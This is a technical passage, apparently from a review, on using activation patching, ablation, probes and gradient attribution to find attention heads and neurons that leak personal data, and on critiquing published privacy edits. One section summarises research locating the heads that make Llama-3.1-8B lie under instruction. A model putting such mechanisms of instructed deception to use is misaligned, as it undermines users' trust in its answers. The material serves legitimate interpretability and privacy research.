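Activation patching gives the engineer the most control. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *HydraHead* to find the heads that retrieve a fact from a long document. They made a second version of each document, changing only the fact's value to another of the same type and token length. They then ran the model on the original, inserted one head's output from the second version, and measured how far this lowered the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of the right answer relative to that of the other value. Corrupting the activations with random noise would have been easier, but it pushes them outside their normal range.

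For Jane Doe, the partner prompt could be "The email address of John Roe is", provided both names have the same number of tokens. The score would be the logit of Jane's address minus the logit of John's, at the first token where the addresses differ. Using "The phone number of Jane Doe is" as the partner would instead reveal heads that carry the type of information requested rather than the person's identity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which different heads can look necessary depending on whether one swaps two names or changes the sentence template.

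Patching also works in the opposite direction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, started from prompts that gave the model no useful information about its task, for example because the labels on the worked examples were shuffled. They then inserted each head's average output from informative prompts:

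effect of head = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

Patching tests whether the head's output helps to restore the answer, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs the head. The results can differ. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compared the heads with index 2 in every layer of a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Ablation had the largest effect in layer 0, and patching in layer 6.

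### Why the slice has to come before W_O

All four methods have to act on the head's output before the output projection W_O mixes the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, each with a single number as its output, and

W_O = [1 1; 2 −1]

If the heads output a and b, the layer adds (a + 2b, a − b) to the residual stream. With a = 3 and b = 1, it adds (5, 2).

Removing the first head correctly means setting a to zero, which gives (2, −1). Zeroing the first entry after W_O instead gives (0, 2), which deletes part of the second head's contribution and leaves part of the first head's in place. If a = 0 and b = 1, the first head contributes nothing and the layer's output is (2, −1), so removing that head should change nothing. Zeroing the first entry still changes the output to (0, −1), and the engineer would blame the first head for any damage this causes.

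This error explains the correlation of 0.057 between the two sets of head effects in GPT-2 small. It is easy to make because zeroing part of the attention block's output is a natural way to write the test. When Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and correcting the code again replaced every head in the top five. An automatic check can catch the error by confirming that the code zeroes exactly one head's section of the input to W_O, leaves the other sections unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off.

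### A score with room to move

Huang tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the copying task, the prompt gives four random words and repeats the first three, and the model has to produce the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it has to add two numbers from 1 to 20. Its accuracy was 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic.

Neither accuracy is useful for measuring damage from the ablation, because arithmetic accuracy can't fall below zero and copying accuracy falls only if the damage makes a wrong word more probable than the right one. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can rise or fall on every prompt. It averaged −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic.

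The same problem affects leakage rates. Suppose an address has six tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. If an ablation lowers every probability to 0.6, each token is still the most probable one, so a model that always picks the most probable token still outputs the address, and the leakage rate doesn't change. But the log-probability of the whole address drops from −0.6 to −3.1 nats, and the chance of producing it by random sampling from 53% to 5%.

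### Held-out prompts and control heads

Picking the heads with the largest effects favours heads that did well by chance on the prompts used, just as picking the best probes does. Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured their effects on the second. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so luck had played little part in the choice.

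An engineer who picks heads by probe score needs the same precaution, because trying several values for the number of heads, or dropping heads with small effects, also means choosing heads based on the result.

Huang compared the five selected heads with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times. The random-head control took any five of the 144 heads. The layer-matched control took the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set (three from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11), choosing only from the unselected heads. Layer matching matters because removing almost any head from an early layer may disrupt everything that follows. High probe scores also often cluster in a few middle layers, and without layer-matched controls an engineer can't tell whether the heads matter or only their layers.

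These are the average losses in log-probability per head, in nats:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A loss of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66. None of the 1,000 random sets or the 1,000 layer-matched sets had as large an effect in either model. The p-value for each comparison is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, because Huang's formula adds one to both the number of sets that match the result and the number of draws. These controls, unlike the high scores alone, are evidence that the selected heads affect copying far more than others do.

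The comparison with arithmetic weakened the conclusion for GPT-2 small. Intervening on the selected heads hurt copying by 0.139 nats more than it hurt arithmetic, which puts the harm to arithmetic at about 0.27 nats, roughly two thirds of the harm to copying. About 8% of the random sets had at least as large a difference between the tasks (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The selected heads still affected copying more than both controls did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), so there is no good evidence that these heads are specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads passed the same test (p = 0.001).

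Arithmetic is a questionable comparison task for these models. Neither got any sums right, so a change in the log-probability of the correct answer doesn't show that an edit damaged an ability. For a privacy edit, a better comparison would be a task that resembles the target and that the model does well, such as recalling a company's public contact address.

Huang also removed the heads only one at a time. The figure of 0.412 is an average of five separate effects, and the controls are averages from the same list of single-head results. A thousand draws therefore take almost no extra compute, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads at once.

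### When another head takes over

Suppose two heads can each supply Jane Doe's address, and the model recites it if either one does. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the address. Testing the heads one at a time would therefore show no effect for either, although removing both stops the leak. If the model instead needs both heads, removing either one stops the leak, and adding up the two effects would count the same prevented leak twice.

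The best-known real case is a task in which GPT-2 small must continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads, called name movers, that write the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's logit lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads made up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing these backup heads along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

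Tests on the intact model are poor at finding such backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in several ways and measured how well each ranking picked out the eight known backups. Single-head ablation had an AUROC of 0.603, and the best method based on gradients in the intact model had 0.665. Their own score compares two measurements:

score = (effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

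This reached an AUROC of 0.941 with only about two runs per head on each prompt. To check that the score didn't just respond to damage in general, they started from other sets of three heads whose removal disrupted the model about as much as removing the name movers did. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether backup heads really switch on. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the compensation is a fixed response that is already present in the intact model. In their account, a later unit's contribution to the answer is a straight-line function of the dose λ given to the earlier one:

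contribution = c + γλ

If c = 0.4 and γ = −0.6, the later unit contributes −0.2 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.4 when the earlier unit's signal is removed (λ = 0). The later unit goes from slightly opposing the answer to supporting it, without any change in how it works.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. If they are right, even an edit that only weakens a head will cause some compensation, in proportion to the weakening.

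On either account, single-head tests understate importance. Tan and colleagues may have run into this when they replaced most of a model's attention heads with a more efficient kind. Patching one head at a time had identified about 6.5% of the heads as critical for retrieval, but the model still lost noticeable ability when around 10% of the heads kept full attention. They list incomplete estimates of importance and limits of their architecture and training as possible causes.

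An engineer should therefore replace the selected heads together, in growing sets such as the top 5, 10, 20 and 48, and compare each set with random sets of the same size. This comparison matters more as the sets grow, because removing many heads harms the model whichever heads are chosen. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed 800 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B at random, and the model's accuracy on a pattern-completion task fell from 71.5% to below 50%.

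### A case where a few heads carry most of an effect

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how a model's activations change when it is told to lie. At each layer, they took the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, once the activations for true and false statements had separated, this direction was about the same whether the model was told to be honest or to lie. From around layer 9, the direction under lying instructions began to turn away from the honest one, and by the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way.

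To find the heads responsible for lying, the researchers ran the model with honest instructions and patched each head, replacing its output with its average from the lying runs. They used 20 different instructions to lie, with up to 100 statements each. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer when patched alone, and the few with large effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Patching only a handful of the top-ranked heads together reproduced most of the change in behaviour, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing.

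The same patches also made the direction turn in the honest runs. Yang and colleagues claim only that the turn and the lying have a common cause, not that the turn causes the lying, because the heads could produce each separately.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a random set of 30 heads has only about three in layers 13 to 15. The comparison shows that the selected heads matter more than heads drawn from the whole model, but showing that they matter more than other heads in the same layers would require a control with random heads from those layers.

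A result like this also holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Davidson and colleagues gave models the same tasks as worked examples and as written instructions, and listed the 20 heads with the largest effects for each form. In two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the lists had only four heads in common. Two random lists would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap isn't chance, but most of the top heads differed between the two forms. The heads that matter when a model continues an old email may also differ from those that matter when a user asks for the address directly. The test prompts should include every form of request that the edit is supposed to block.

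### Probe rankings, measured effects and gradients

Pinier and colleagues compared ranking heads by what they represent with ranking them by what they do. They tested 17 models on completing abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B. One score measured how similar a head's outputs were for items with the same pattern, even when the words, language or format changed. Like a linear probe, this score measures the information in a head's output without using the model's answers. A second score estimated each head's effect on the answer.

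They then removed heads in the order of each ranking. Removing heads by estimated effect lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the largest difference when 12.5% of all heads were removed. Removing them by what they represented lowered accuracy by at most 20.7 points more than random removal, at 19.5% of heads. The representational ranking found heads that mattered, but much less efficiently.

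A third ranking, for heads that attend to the odd symbol out, was worse than random selection at finding heads that matter. Removing the top 800 heads on this list left Llama-3.1-70B with 63.5% accuracy, well above the result of removing 800 random heads. Heads can therefore have a clear, interpretable pattern and still matter less than average.

Measuring the heads' effects directly takes far more computation than probing. For a model with 1,024 heads, training every probe takes one run per prompt, but ablating every head separately takes 1,024. Tan and colleagues reduced the number of runs by patching all the heads in a layer at once, then testing individual heads only in the layers that mattered. If eight of 32 layers matter, this takes 32 + 8 × 32 = 288 runs per prompt. The shortcut could miss a layer in which two important heads have opposite effects that cancel.

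Attribution patching is cheaper still. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when each number in a head's output changes slightly:

estimated effect = gradient · (replacement output − current output)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, so each prompt takes about three passes however many heads there are. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 between the gradient-based estimates and the effects of real patching, and the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the gradient-based method is much better at finding the most important heads than at ordering the rest.

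The gradient estimate is wrong when the score doesn't change linearly. Suppose the probability of a leak is sigmoid(x), where one head contributes 10 to x and the others contribute −3, so x = 7. Removing the head lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.047. But the slope of the sigmoid at x = 7 is only about 0.0009, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.009. Using x itself as the score, which corresponds to a difference between logits, gives the correct effect of 10.

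Gradients computed only in the intact model also miss backup heads, but comparing gradients from before and after the name movers are removed can identify them. When Gong and colleagues made this comparison, the AUROC rose to 0.938, almost as high as with real ablation.

A probe ranking includes heads whose information the model doesn't use and leaves out heads whose contribution can be read only in combination with others. An effect ranking leaves out backup heads and doesn't show what a head contributes, so a head may rank high because the model needs it to write coherent text. Attribution patching takes little enough compute to run on every head alongside the probes. Heads that rank high on both lists are the best candidates, and those that rank high only by effect are worth adding to the set under test.

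### The test in order

1. Set aside prompts about people and in templates that played no part in choosing the heads. Include every form of request that the edit should block.
2. Choose a score that can move in both directions, such as the log-probability of the whole address.
3. Check that the code changes one head's section before W_O and nothing else.
4. Estimate the effect of every head by attribution patching, and add any strong heads that the probes missed.
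5. Patch the selected heads together, in sets of increasing size, with outputs from a matched prompt about another person. Repeat with mean ablation, and treat a result that appears only under zero ablation with suspicion.
6. Do the same with many random sets and many layer-matched sets of the same size.
7. Remove the selected heads, measure the remaining ones again, and add those whose effect has grown.
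8. Repeat the comparison on the held-out prompts and on a similar task that the model should still be able to do.
9. Build the edit only if the selected set beats both kinds of control on the held-out prompts. If it affects the other task about as much, choose a narrower edit or different heads.

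## Editing at the selected heads or layers, and the results reported

Published edits for sensitive information overwrite the activation at a chosen head or layer, add a vector to it, or remove part of it. When researchers use a probe map to select heads and edit them without first replacing them to see whether they matter, the edit's results are the only evidence that they chose the right place. That evidence is hard to judge without results for the same edit at other heads or layers.

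### Steering the decision to disclose

Kim and colleagues built a method called REPAIR to make an assistant follow its user's own privacy policy. Each test prompt contains a made-up profile with 26 fields, such as email address, allergies and religious beliefs. The prompt also contains a task, a policy that lists the fields the assistant may share, and a question about one field. The right reply is either the field's value or the exact sentence "I refuse to answer".

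The probes predict which of three situations a prompt describes: the assistant should share the field, refuse because the policy forbids sharing it, or refuse because the task doesn't need it. Kim and colleagues trained a probe for each head on 100 examples of each situation, using the head's output at the last token of the prompt. They ranked the heads by AUROC and kept the top 10 to 50, depending on the model and policy.

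On a new prompt, the probes for the selected heads vote on the situation. The outcome determines how the method changes each selected head's output z while the model generates its reply:

- Refusal because of the policy: z → μ_policy
- Refusal because of the task: z → μ_task
- Disclosure: z → z + α d

Each μ is the head's average output at the last token of correct replies in that situation. The vector d has length 1 and points from the midpoint of the two refusal averages toward the disclosure average. The strength α is between 1 and 10.

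Overwriting works for refusals because every refusal is the same sentence. A disclosure has to contain a particular phone number or allergy, which an average over many disclosures would erase. When Kim and colleagues overwrote the heads for disclosures as well, Qwen2.5-3B wrongly refused 84.87% of permitted requests under a policy that allows sharing health data, compared with 57.82% without any edit.

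The paper measures over-refusal, the share of permitted requests that the model fails to answer, and over-sharing, the share of forbidden requests that it fails to refuse. It combines them into one score:

policy error = √(over-refusal² + over-sharing²)

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-3B under Privacy-Max, a policy that lets the assistant share only the user's name. Editing 20 heads lowered the policy error from 71.11 to 6.78. Over-refusal fell from 67.06% to 4.71%, and over-sharing from 23.65% to 4.87%.

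Over-refusal has the most influence on this score but is measured on very few prompts. The published percentages are consistent with 85 prompts that ask for the name and 3,451 that call for a refusal. If those counts are right, the unedited model wrongly withheld the name 57 times and the edited model 4 times. The drop in over-sharing matters more for privacy, and although it is smaller, it is measured on far more prompts.

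On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, REPAIR mostly made the model share more. Before editing, this model rarely over-shared, and its main fault was refusing permitted requests. Over-sharing fell under two policies, but it rose from 6.77% to 7.79% under Health-Open, which allows sharing health data, and from 4.55% to 4.97% under Preference-Open, which allows sharing hobbies and similar preferences. These increases are small enough to be due to chance.

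The combined score can also rank methods in an order a privacy engineer would reject. On Qwen2.5-7B under Privacy-Max, prompting the model to think step by step gave a policy error of 22.72, compared with 32.97 for REPAIR. But the step-by-step prompt led to over-sharing in 22.23% of cases, compared with 1.45% for REPAIR.

Part of the method may work without an edit. The vote alone identified the right situation for 91% to 99.6% of prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, so a program could use it to print the refusal directly. Kim and colleagues compared REPAIR with two kinds of prompting and two other steering methods, but not with this simpler system.

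The reported tests suggest that a fixed message would do well. Under Contact-Open, which allows sharing contact details, steering only the disclosures on Qwen2.5-3B left over-refusal at 34.45%, the same as with the full method. Overwriting the heads for refusals reduced only over-sharing, from 26.56% to 3.97%, and a fixed message could have done that too. The edit would be more useful for an assistant that writes free text and has to leave one detail out of a longer reply.

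Kim and colleagues also chose a single set of heads using examples from all four policies. In three of the four cases, these shared heads did better than heads chosen separately for each policy, so the useful heads probably respond to privacy policies in general rather than to particular fields.

The other experiment compared editing 16 heads with editing a whole layer of the residual stream, which has as many dimensions as 16 heads in this model. Editing the heads gave a lower policy error under all four policies. Under Privacy-Max, the error was 50.48 with these 16 heads but 6.78 with the 20 heads in the main experiment. Either the four extra heads account for this large difference, or the two experiments differed in other settings. Either way, the main experiment's result depends heavily on tuning.

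### What random heads achieved

Kim and colleagues also ran REPAIR on randomly chosen heads in Qwen2.5-7B, using as many heads as in the selected set. The share in the last column is the improvement with random heads divided by the improvement with selected heads. For Health-Open, that is (42.06 − 31.74) / (42.06 − 27.67), or about 72%.

| Policy | Error without edit | Error with random heads | Error with selected heads | Share of the gain that random heads achieved |
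|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 74.16 | 56.54 | 32.97 | 43% |
| Contact-Open | 75.69 | 54.36 | 18.99 | 38% |
| Health-Open | 42.06 | 31.74 | 27.67 | 72% |
| Preference-Open | 59.00 | 53.21 | 24.46 | 17% |

The selected heads did better than random heads under every policy, but by very different margins. Under Preference-Open, editing random heads achieved little, so the choice of heads seems to matter. Under Health-Open, editing random heads gave most of the benefit, and selecting heads by probe ranking added only about four points.

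The over-sharing results support the choice of heads somewhat more strongly than the over-refusal results do. Editing random heads raised over-sharing above the unedited level under all four policies, for example from 6.77% to 10.61% under Health-Open. Editing the selected heads resulted in less over-sharing than editing random ones under every policy. Over-refusal under Health-Open differed little between the two sets, at 26.55% and 29.92%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 595 permitted requests, so the gap is about 20 requests, which could easily be chance.

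The paper gives one result per policy for random heads and does not state how many random sets were tested. If there was only one, the 72% and the 17% could both change a lot with a different set. The paper's confidence intervals for its main results cover variation between prompts, not between sets of heads.

The random heads also do not appear to have been drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, most of the selected heads were beyond layer 20. If the same is true of the 7B model, the selected heads were mostly in late layers and the random heads were spread throughout the model. Late layers may be a better place for this edit, and random heads from the same layers might have done as well as the selected ones.

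The vote further complicates the comparison. Kim and colleagues describe using the same procedure for both sets of heads, in which the edited heads also vote on which edit to apply. If the random heads voted too, they probably chose the wrong edit more often, since their probes had lower scores. That would have raised the error even if random heads were just as good a place to edit.

A fairer test would use the same votes for both sets, such as those of the selected heads, and change only which heads are edited. The reverse experiment, with the random heads voting and the selected heads edited, would measure how much the vote contributes. Both could use 100 or more layer-matched sets, because the test prompts and replies are short.

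### Removing memorised addresses at one layer

PrivacyScalpel is the best-known probe-guided edit for memorised information. Frikha and colleagues edit the residual stream at one layer instead of editing individual heads. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b on the Enron archive of corporate emails, then prompted the models for the email addresses of 3,300 people, using four templates per person, such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". Gemma gave the right address for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or about 680.

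Their probes for text containing an email address were most accurate at layer 9 in Gemma. There they trained a sparse autoencoder, which turns each activation a into features z and then reconstructs it as â:

z = TopK(W_enc (a − b))

â = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the 512 largest of 65,536 features and sets the rest to zero. At each step of the reply, the edit changes z only at the latest token, before the reconstruction â replaces a.

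Frikha and colleagues tried two kinds of edit, ablation and steering. Ablation zeroes the features that were most active on email addresses in 1,538 Enron passages. Steering adds a scaled vector to the active features, z → z + αv, with a negative α to move them away from values associated with text that contains an email address. The vector v comes either from the weights of a probe trained on the features or from the difference between the average features of text with and without email addresses.

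They also ran each edit directly on the activation, without the autoencoder. Utility in this table is average accuracy on three question-answering tests:

| Edit on Gemma2-2b | Leakage, with autoencoder | Utility | Leakage, without | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Ablating 2,000 entries | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steering along the probe, α = −300 | 0.00% | 57.96% | 0.02% | 56.68% |
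| The same, on the top features only | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Steering along the difference in averages, α = −200 | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

All of these edits nearly eliminated leakage on the test prompts, but even a measured rate of zero is evidence of a low true rate only for similar prompts. Results were similar on Llama2-7b, where the best setting reduced leakage from 2.92% to zero and lowered utility by about half a point.

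Frikha and colleagues conclude that editing autoencoder features is better than editing the raw activation. The table supports this for some edits but not for steering along the difference in averages, which reduced utility more with the autoencoder. The ablation comparison is also uneven, because zeroing 2,000 entries removes 87% of Gemma2-2b's 2,304-entry activation, while 2,000 features are 3% of the autoencoder's total.

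Zeroing 87% of the entries lowered utility by 3.4 points, so these tests seem not very sensitive to the edit, perhaps because it affects a single token at a time. They also don't measure whether the model can still recall public contact addresses.

### Whether layer 9 was the right place

Each probe's input was the average activation over a whole text, and in the positive examples that text included the address itself, so a probe could succeed by detecting the address's tokens. The accuracies suggest that this happened. The probe reached 92.9% after the first layer, before the model could have done much processing. The highest accuracy was 94.7%, and the lowest was 91.5%, at the last layer.

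The accuracy curve is so flat that the best layer depends partly on chance. On the validation set of about 8,390 texts, layer 9 beat layer 5 by 0.19 percentage points, or about 16 texts. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.24 points, so layer 5, 6 or 10 could easily have scored highest on a different sample.

The probe's label also matches the attack poorly, because a prompt such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is" contains no address and would count as a negative example.

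Frikha and colleagues also inserted autoencoders at several layers without editing any features, and measured leakage again. Leakage stayed at 5.15% with the autoencoder at layer 9, but fell to 5.05% at layer 10, 4.9% at layer 11 and 3.27% at layer 20. They interpret this as confirmation that layer 9 represents personal information best.

But the check measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. Leakage falls if the reconstruction loses something the model needs to recite an address; otherwise it stays the same, whether or not the layer is a good place for an edit. The drop at layer 20 could even mean that the activation there contains information essential to the addresses that the autoencoder fails to preserve.

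The result still shows that at layer 9 the autoencoder alone does not reduce leakage, so the reduction in the main experiment came from the edits. Testing the choice of layer would require running the same edits at other layers, tuning the strength separately at each one, and comparing leakage at equal utility. Frikha and colleagues report no such comparison. PrivacyScalpel therefore provides almost no evidence that the probe was needed to find layer 9, although it is good evidence that this edit suppresses addresses there.

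The direction of the edit depended on the probe's training data. With 1% of the data, steering along the probe at α = −250 left leakage at 2.52% instead of zero. Ablation worked about as well with the small sample as with the full one.

### Putting removed information back

*PrivacyRestore* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of head selection for the opposite purpose. It protects users who send medical or legal questions to a model on someone else's server. The user's device deletes sensitive phrases, such as "HIV", then sends the question with a noisy vector that represents them. The server adds this vector to selected attention heads so that the model can still give a useful answer.

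For each type of sensitive phrase (one of their medical datasets has 149), Zeng and colleagues trained a probe on every head to predict from the last token whether the question contained that type. Using different heads for different types would reveal which type a user had deleted, so they combined the rankings into one common set of K heads. A head earns K points for each type where it ranks first, K − 1 where it ranks second, and so on down to 1. The heads with the highest average points form the common set.

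As published, the algorithm averages a head's scores over only the types for which that head made the top K. With K = 175, a head that ranks first for one type and outside the top K for the other 148 has an average of 175, so it is listed above a head that ranks second for all 149 types and has an average of 174. For a common set, the opposite order would be better, and counting the missing types as zero would produce it.

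The edit changes each selected head's output u at the last token:

u → u + ‖u‖ R_h

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and R_h is the head's section of the vector R from the user's device. To build R, the device takes a weighted sum of vectors for the deleted phrases, scales the sum to length 1 and adds random noise. The vectors come from training rather than from the probes. Zeng and colleagues adjusted them until the model's answers to the shortened questions resembled its answers to the full ones.

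They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis or verdict:

| Dataset | Phrases deleted | Phrases deleted, vector added | Full question | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (Pri-DDXPlus) | 33.57% | 62.97% | 64.88% | 94% |
| Medical (Pri-NLICE) | 27.07% | 62.23% | 80.30% | 66% |
| Legal (Pri-SLJA) | 24.92% | 35.47% | 69.57% | 24% |

The method recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on one medical dataset but less than a quarter on the legal one. It also slowed the model to between 64% and 78% of its normal speed.

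The published noise formula is hard to reconcile with these results. It gives the noise an average length of n/ε, where n is the number of entries and ε sets the strength of the privacy protection. For a single head with 128 entries and the paper's ε of 75, the average is 1.7, which is already more than the length of the signal. Either the code scales the noise differently, or the model tolerates large random changes at these heads.

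In their ablation studies, Zeng and colleagues vary the number of heads, the phrase weights and the model. On the first medical dataset, one measure of accuracy rose from 52.20 with 75 heads to 62.95 with 175 and then levelled off. Since 175 is about a sixth of the 1,024 heads in a model of this size, the method depends more on broad coverage than on a few special heads.

Training also makes the choice of heads less critical, because it can compensate for a poorly chosen head by adjusting that head's vector or relying on the other heads. A random-head control for this method would have to train new vectors for each random set, which takes 7 to 10 hours per run. Without that control, the results show that 175 heads are enough to restore the information, but not that the probes found better heads than random selection would have.

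### Attributes the model infers

The edits so far concern information that someone wrote down. A model that screens job applications may also infer an applicant's gender or ethnicity from a name, and the aim of an edit is then to make its recommendation the same whatever it infers. One way to do this is to give every applicant the same value along the direction u that encodes the attribute:

h → h + (m − u·h) u

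where u has length 1 and m is the midpoint between the averages of the two groups. If one group averages 3 along u and the other −1, then m is 1, and an applicant with a value of 4 moves to 1. Using the midpoint instead of zero keeps activations closer to their normal range.

The engineer should first check whether the name has an effect by comparing recommendations for applications that differ only in the name. If it has none, as in *It's How You Ask*, there is nothing to remove and the edit can only do harm.

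If there is an effect, the main difficulty is that qualifications may correlate with the sensitive attribute. He et al. dealt with the same problem in chest X-rays by erasing the sensitive attribute separately within each diagnosis. The equivalent for job applications would be to compute u and m from applicants with similar qualifications.

A probe map is less helpful for this edit than for the others. The applicant's name remains in the prompt, so if the engineer edits only a few heads, other heads can still copy information from the name's tokens. If the engineer edits only one layer, later layers can rebuild what was erased, as Elazar and colleagues found with part of speech. It is safer to edit every token position in every layer, starting with the first layer where the attribute is readable. The map then helps the engineer choose that first layer, but not a small set of heads.

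### Edits located without probes

Several methods estimate how much each part of the model contributes to a leak, rather than locating where information is readable. DEPN, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023 for the early language model BERT, does this for individual neurons in the MLPs. It masks a piece of personal data, uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct token, and sets the top contributors to zero.

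The weakness of this approach is that some neurons contribute to almost every prediction. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, try to exclude these by comparing the leaking model with a second one. They fine-tune the first model on private records and the second on copies in which invented words replace the personal data. For each leaked record, they also make a version x′ with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]". They then measure how far the private model's representation of the record is from the second model's representation of x′:

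J = 1 − cos(h_private(x), h_public(x′))

Gradients give each neuron's contribution C to this distance, once for the record x and once for the version with placeholders. The selection score compares the two:

S = [C(x) − C(x′)] / [|C(x)| + |C(x′)| + ε]

where ε is a small constant. A neuron with contributions of 0.03 and 0.01 scores about 0.5, and one with 0.30 and 0.28 scores about 0.03. Both differences are 0.02, but the second neuron is almost as active without the personal data, so removing it would mostly damage something else. The method, JEPA-PRUNE, sets the neurons that score highest across many leaked records to zero. A "neuron" here is either one unit inside an MLP or one of the numbers in a head's output, before W_O.

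Shaaban and Elmahallawy compared their selection with random neurons drawn in the same numbers from each layer, and with a version of DEPN that they adapted to current models. They used two attacks. In one, the attacker picks the right name for a record from 50 candidates, so guessing gives 2%. In the other, the attacker lets the model write freely and counts the names from the private records. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B after pruning 1.6% of the neurons, or about 1% for the adapted DEPN:

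| | No pruning | Random, layer-matched | JEPA-PRUNE | Adapted DEPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts: right name picked | 40.86% | 21.59% | 8.64% | 2.99% |
| Synthetic texts: names extracted | 474 | 489 | 59 | 91 |
| Synthetic texts: perplexity multiplied by | 1 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 258 |
| Court cases: right name picked | 48.50% | 40.20% | 26.25% | 3.32% |
| Court cases: names extracted | 126 | 80 | 9 | 8 |
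| Court cases: perplexity multiplied by | 1 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 128 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so the adapted DEPN stopped the leaks by ruining the model. This is weak evidence against DEPN itself, which Wu and colleagues designed for a different kind of model. It does suggest that choosing neurons by their raw contribution risks damaging the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing 0.02% of the neurons, chosen this way, multiplied perplexity by 144.

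This random control is better than the one for REPAIR because it matches layers, although it also used only one draw. On the synthetic texts, random pruning achieved 60% of the reduction that pruning the selected neurons did in the name-picking attack, but none of the reduction in extracted names. Running only the name-picking attack would therefore have made the choice of neurons seem much less important than it is for name extraction.

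The selection did not help every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, pruning 1.6% of the neurons at random lowered the name-picking rate on the synthetic texts from 11.96% to 5.98% and raised perplexity by 11%. Pruning the selected neurons lowered the rate slightly further, to 4.65%, but raised perplexity by 79%.

After pruning with JEPA-PRUNE, Gemma seems to write far fewer names of any kind, rather than avoiding the private ones in particular. Of the names it wrote, 8.04% came from the private records before pruning and 8.74% afterwards. The number of private names extracted fell from 474 to 59, which implies that the model wrote about 5,900 different names before pruning and fewer than 700 afterwards.

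Shaaban and Elmahallawy also found that the location of the selected neurons depends on the data, although the target was people's names in both datasets. For the synthetic texts, 57% of the selected neurons in Mistral-7B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B were in the first 16 of the 32 layers. For the court cases, 78% and 67% were in the last 16. An engineer therefore can't reuse the locations found for one collection of records on a model trained on another.

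In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) edit the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Removing a connection stops a head from influencing one later component but leaves its other effects in place. To find the connections, they take 1,000 passages for each of three types of personal data and replace the sensitive item with another of the same type, such as "Berlin" with "New York". They then score every connection for each type, using a gradient-based version of activation patching.

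They keep the connections whose scores are in the top 5% or 1% for all three types:

E = {e : s_i(e) ≥ τ_i for every type i}

where τ_i is the cut-off for type i. The edit sets these connections to zero or to their average value. Requiring a high score for all three types keeps the edit small, but it leaves any connection that serves only names, for example, untouched.

The three types are names, locations and what the paper calls race, which in its example is a nationality ("a Romanian national"). In GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on court cases, an attacker could extract 8.5% of private items before the edit and 1.2% after it, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. The main text reports reductions of 80% to 86% across models, but the abstract gives 65% as the maximum.

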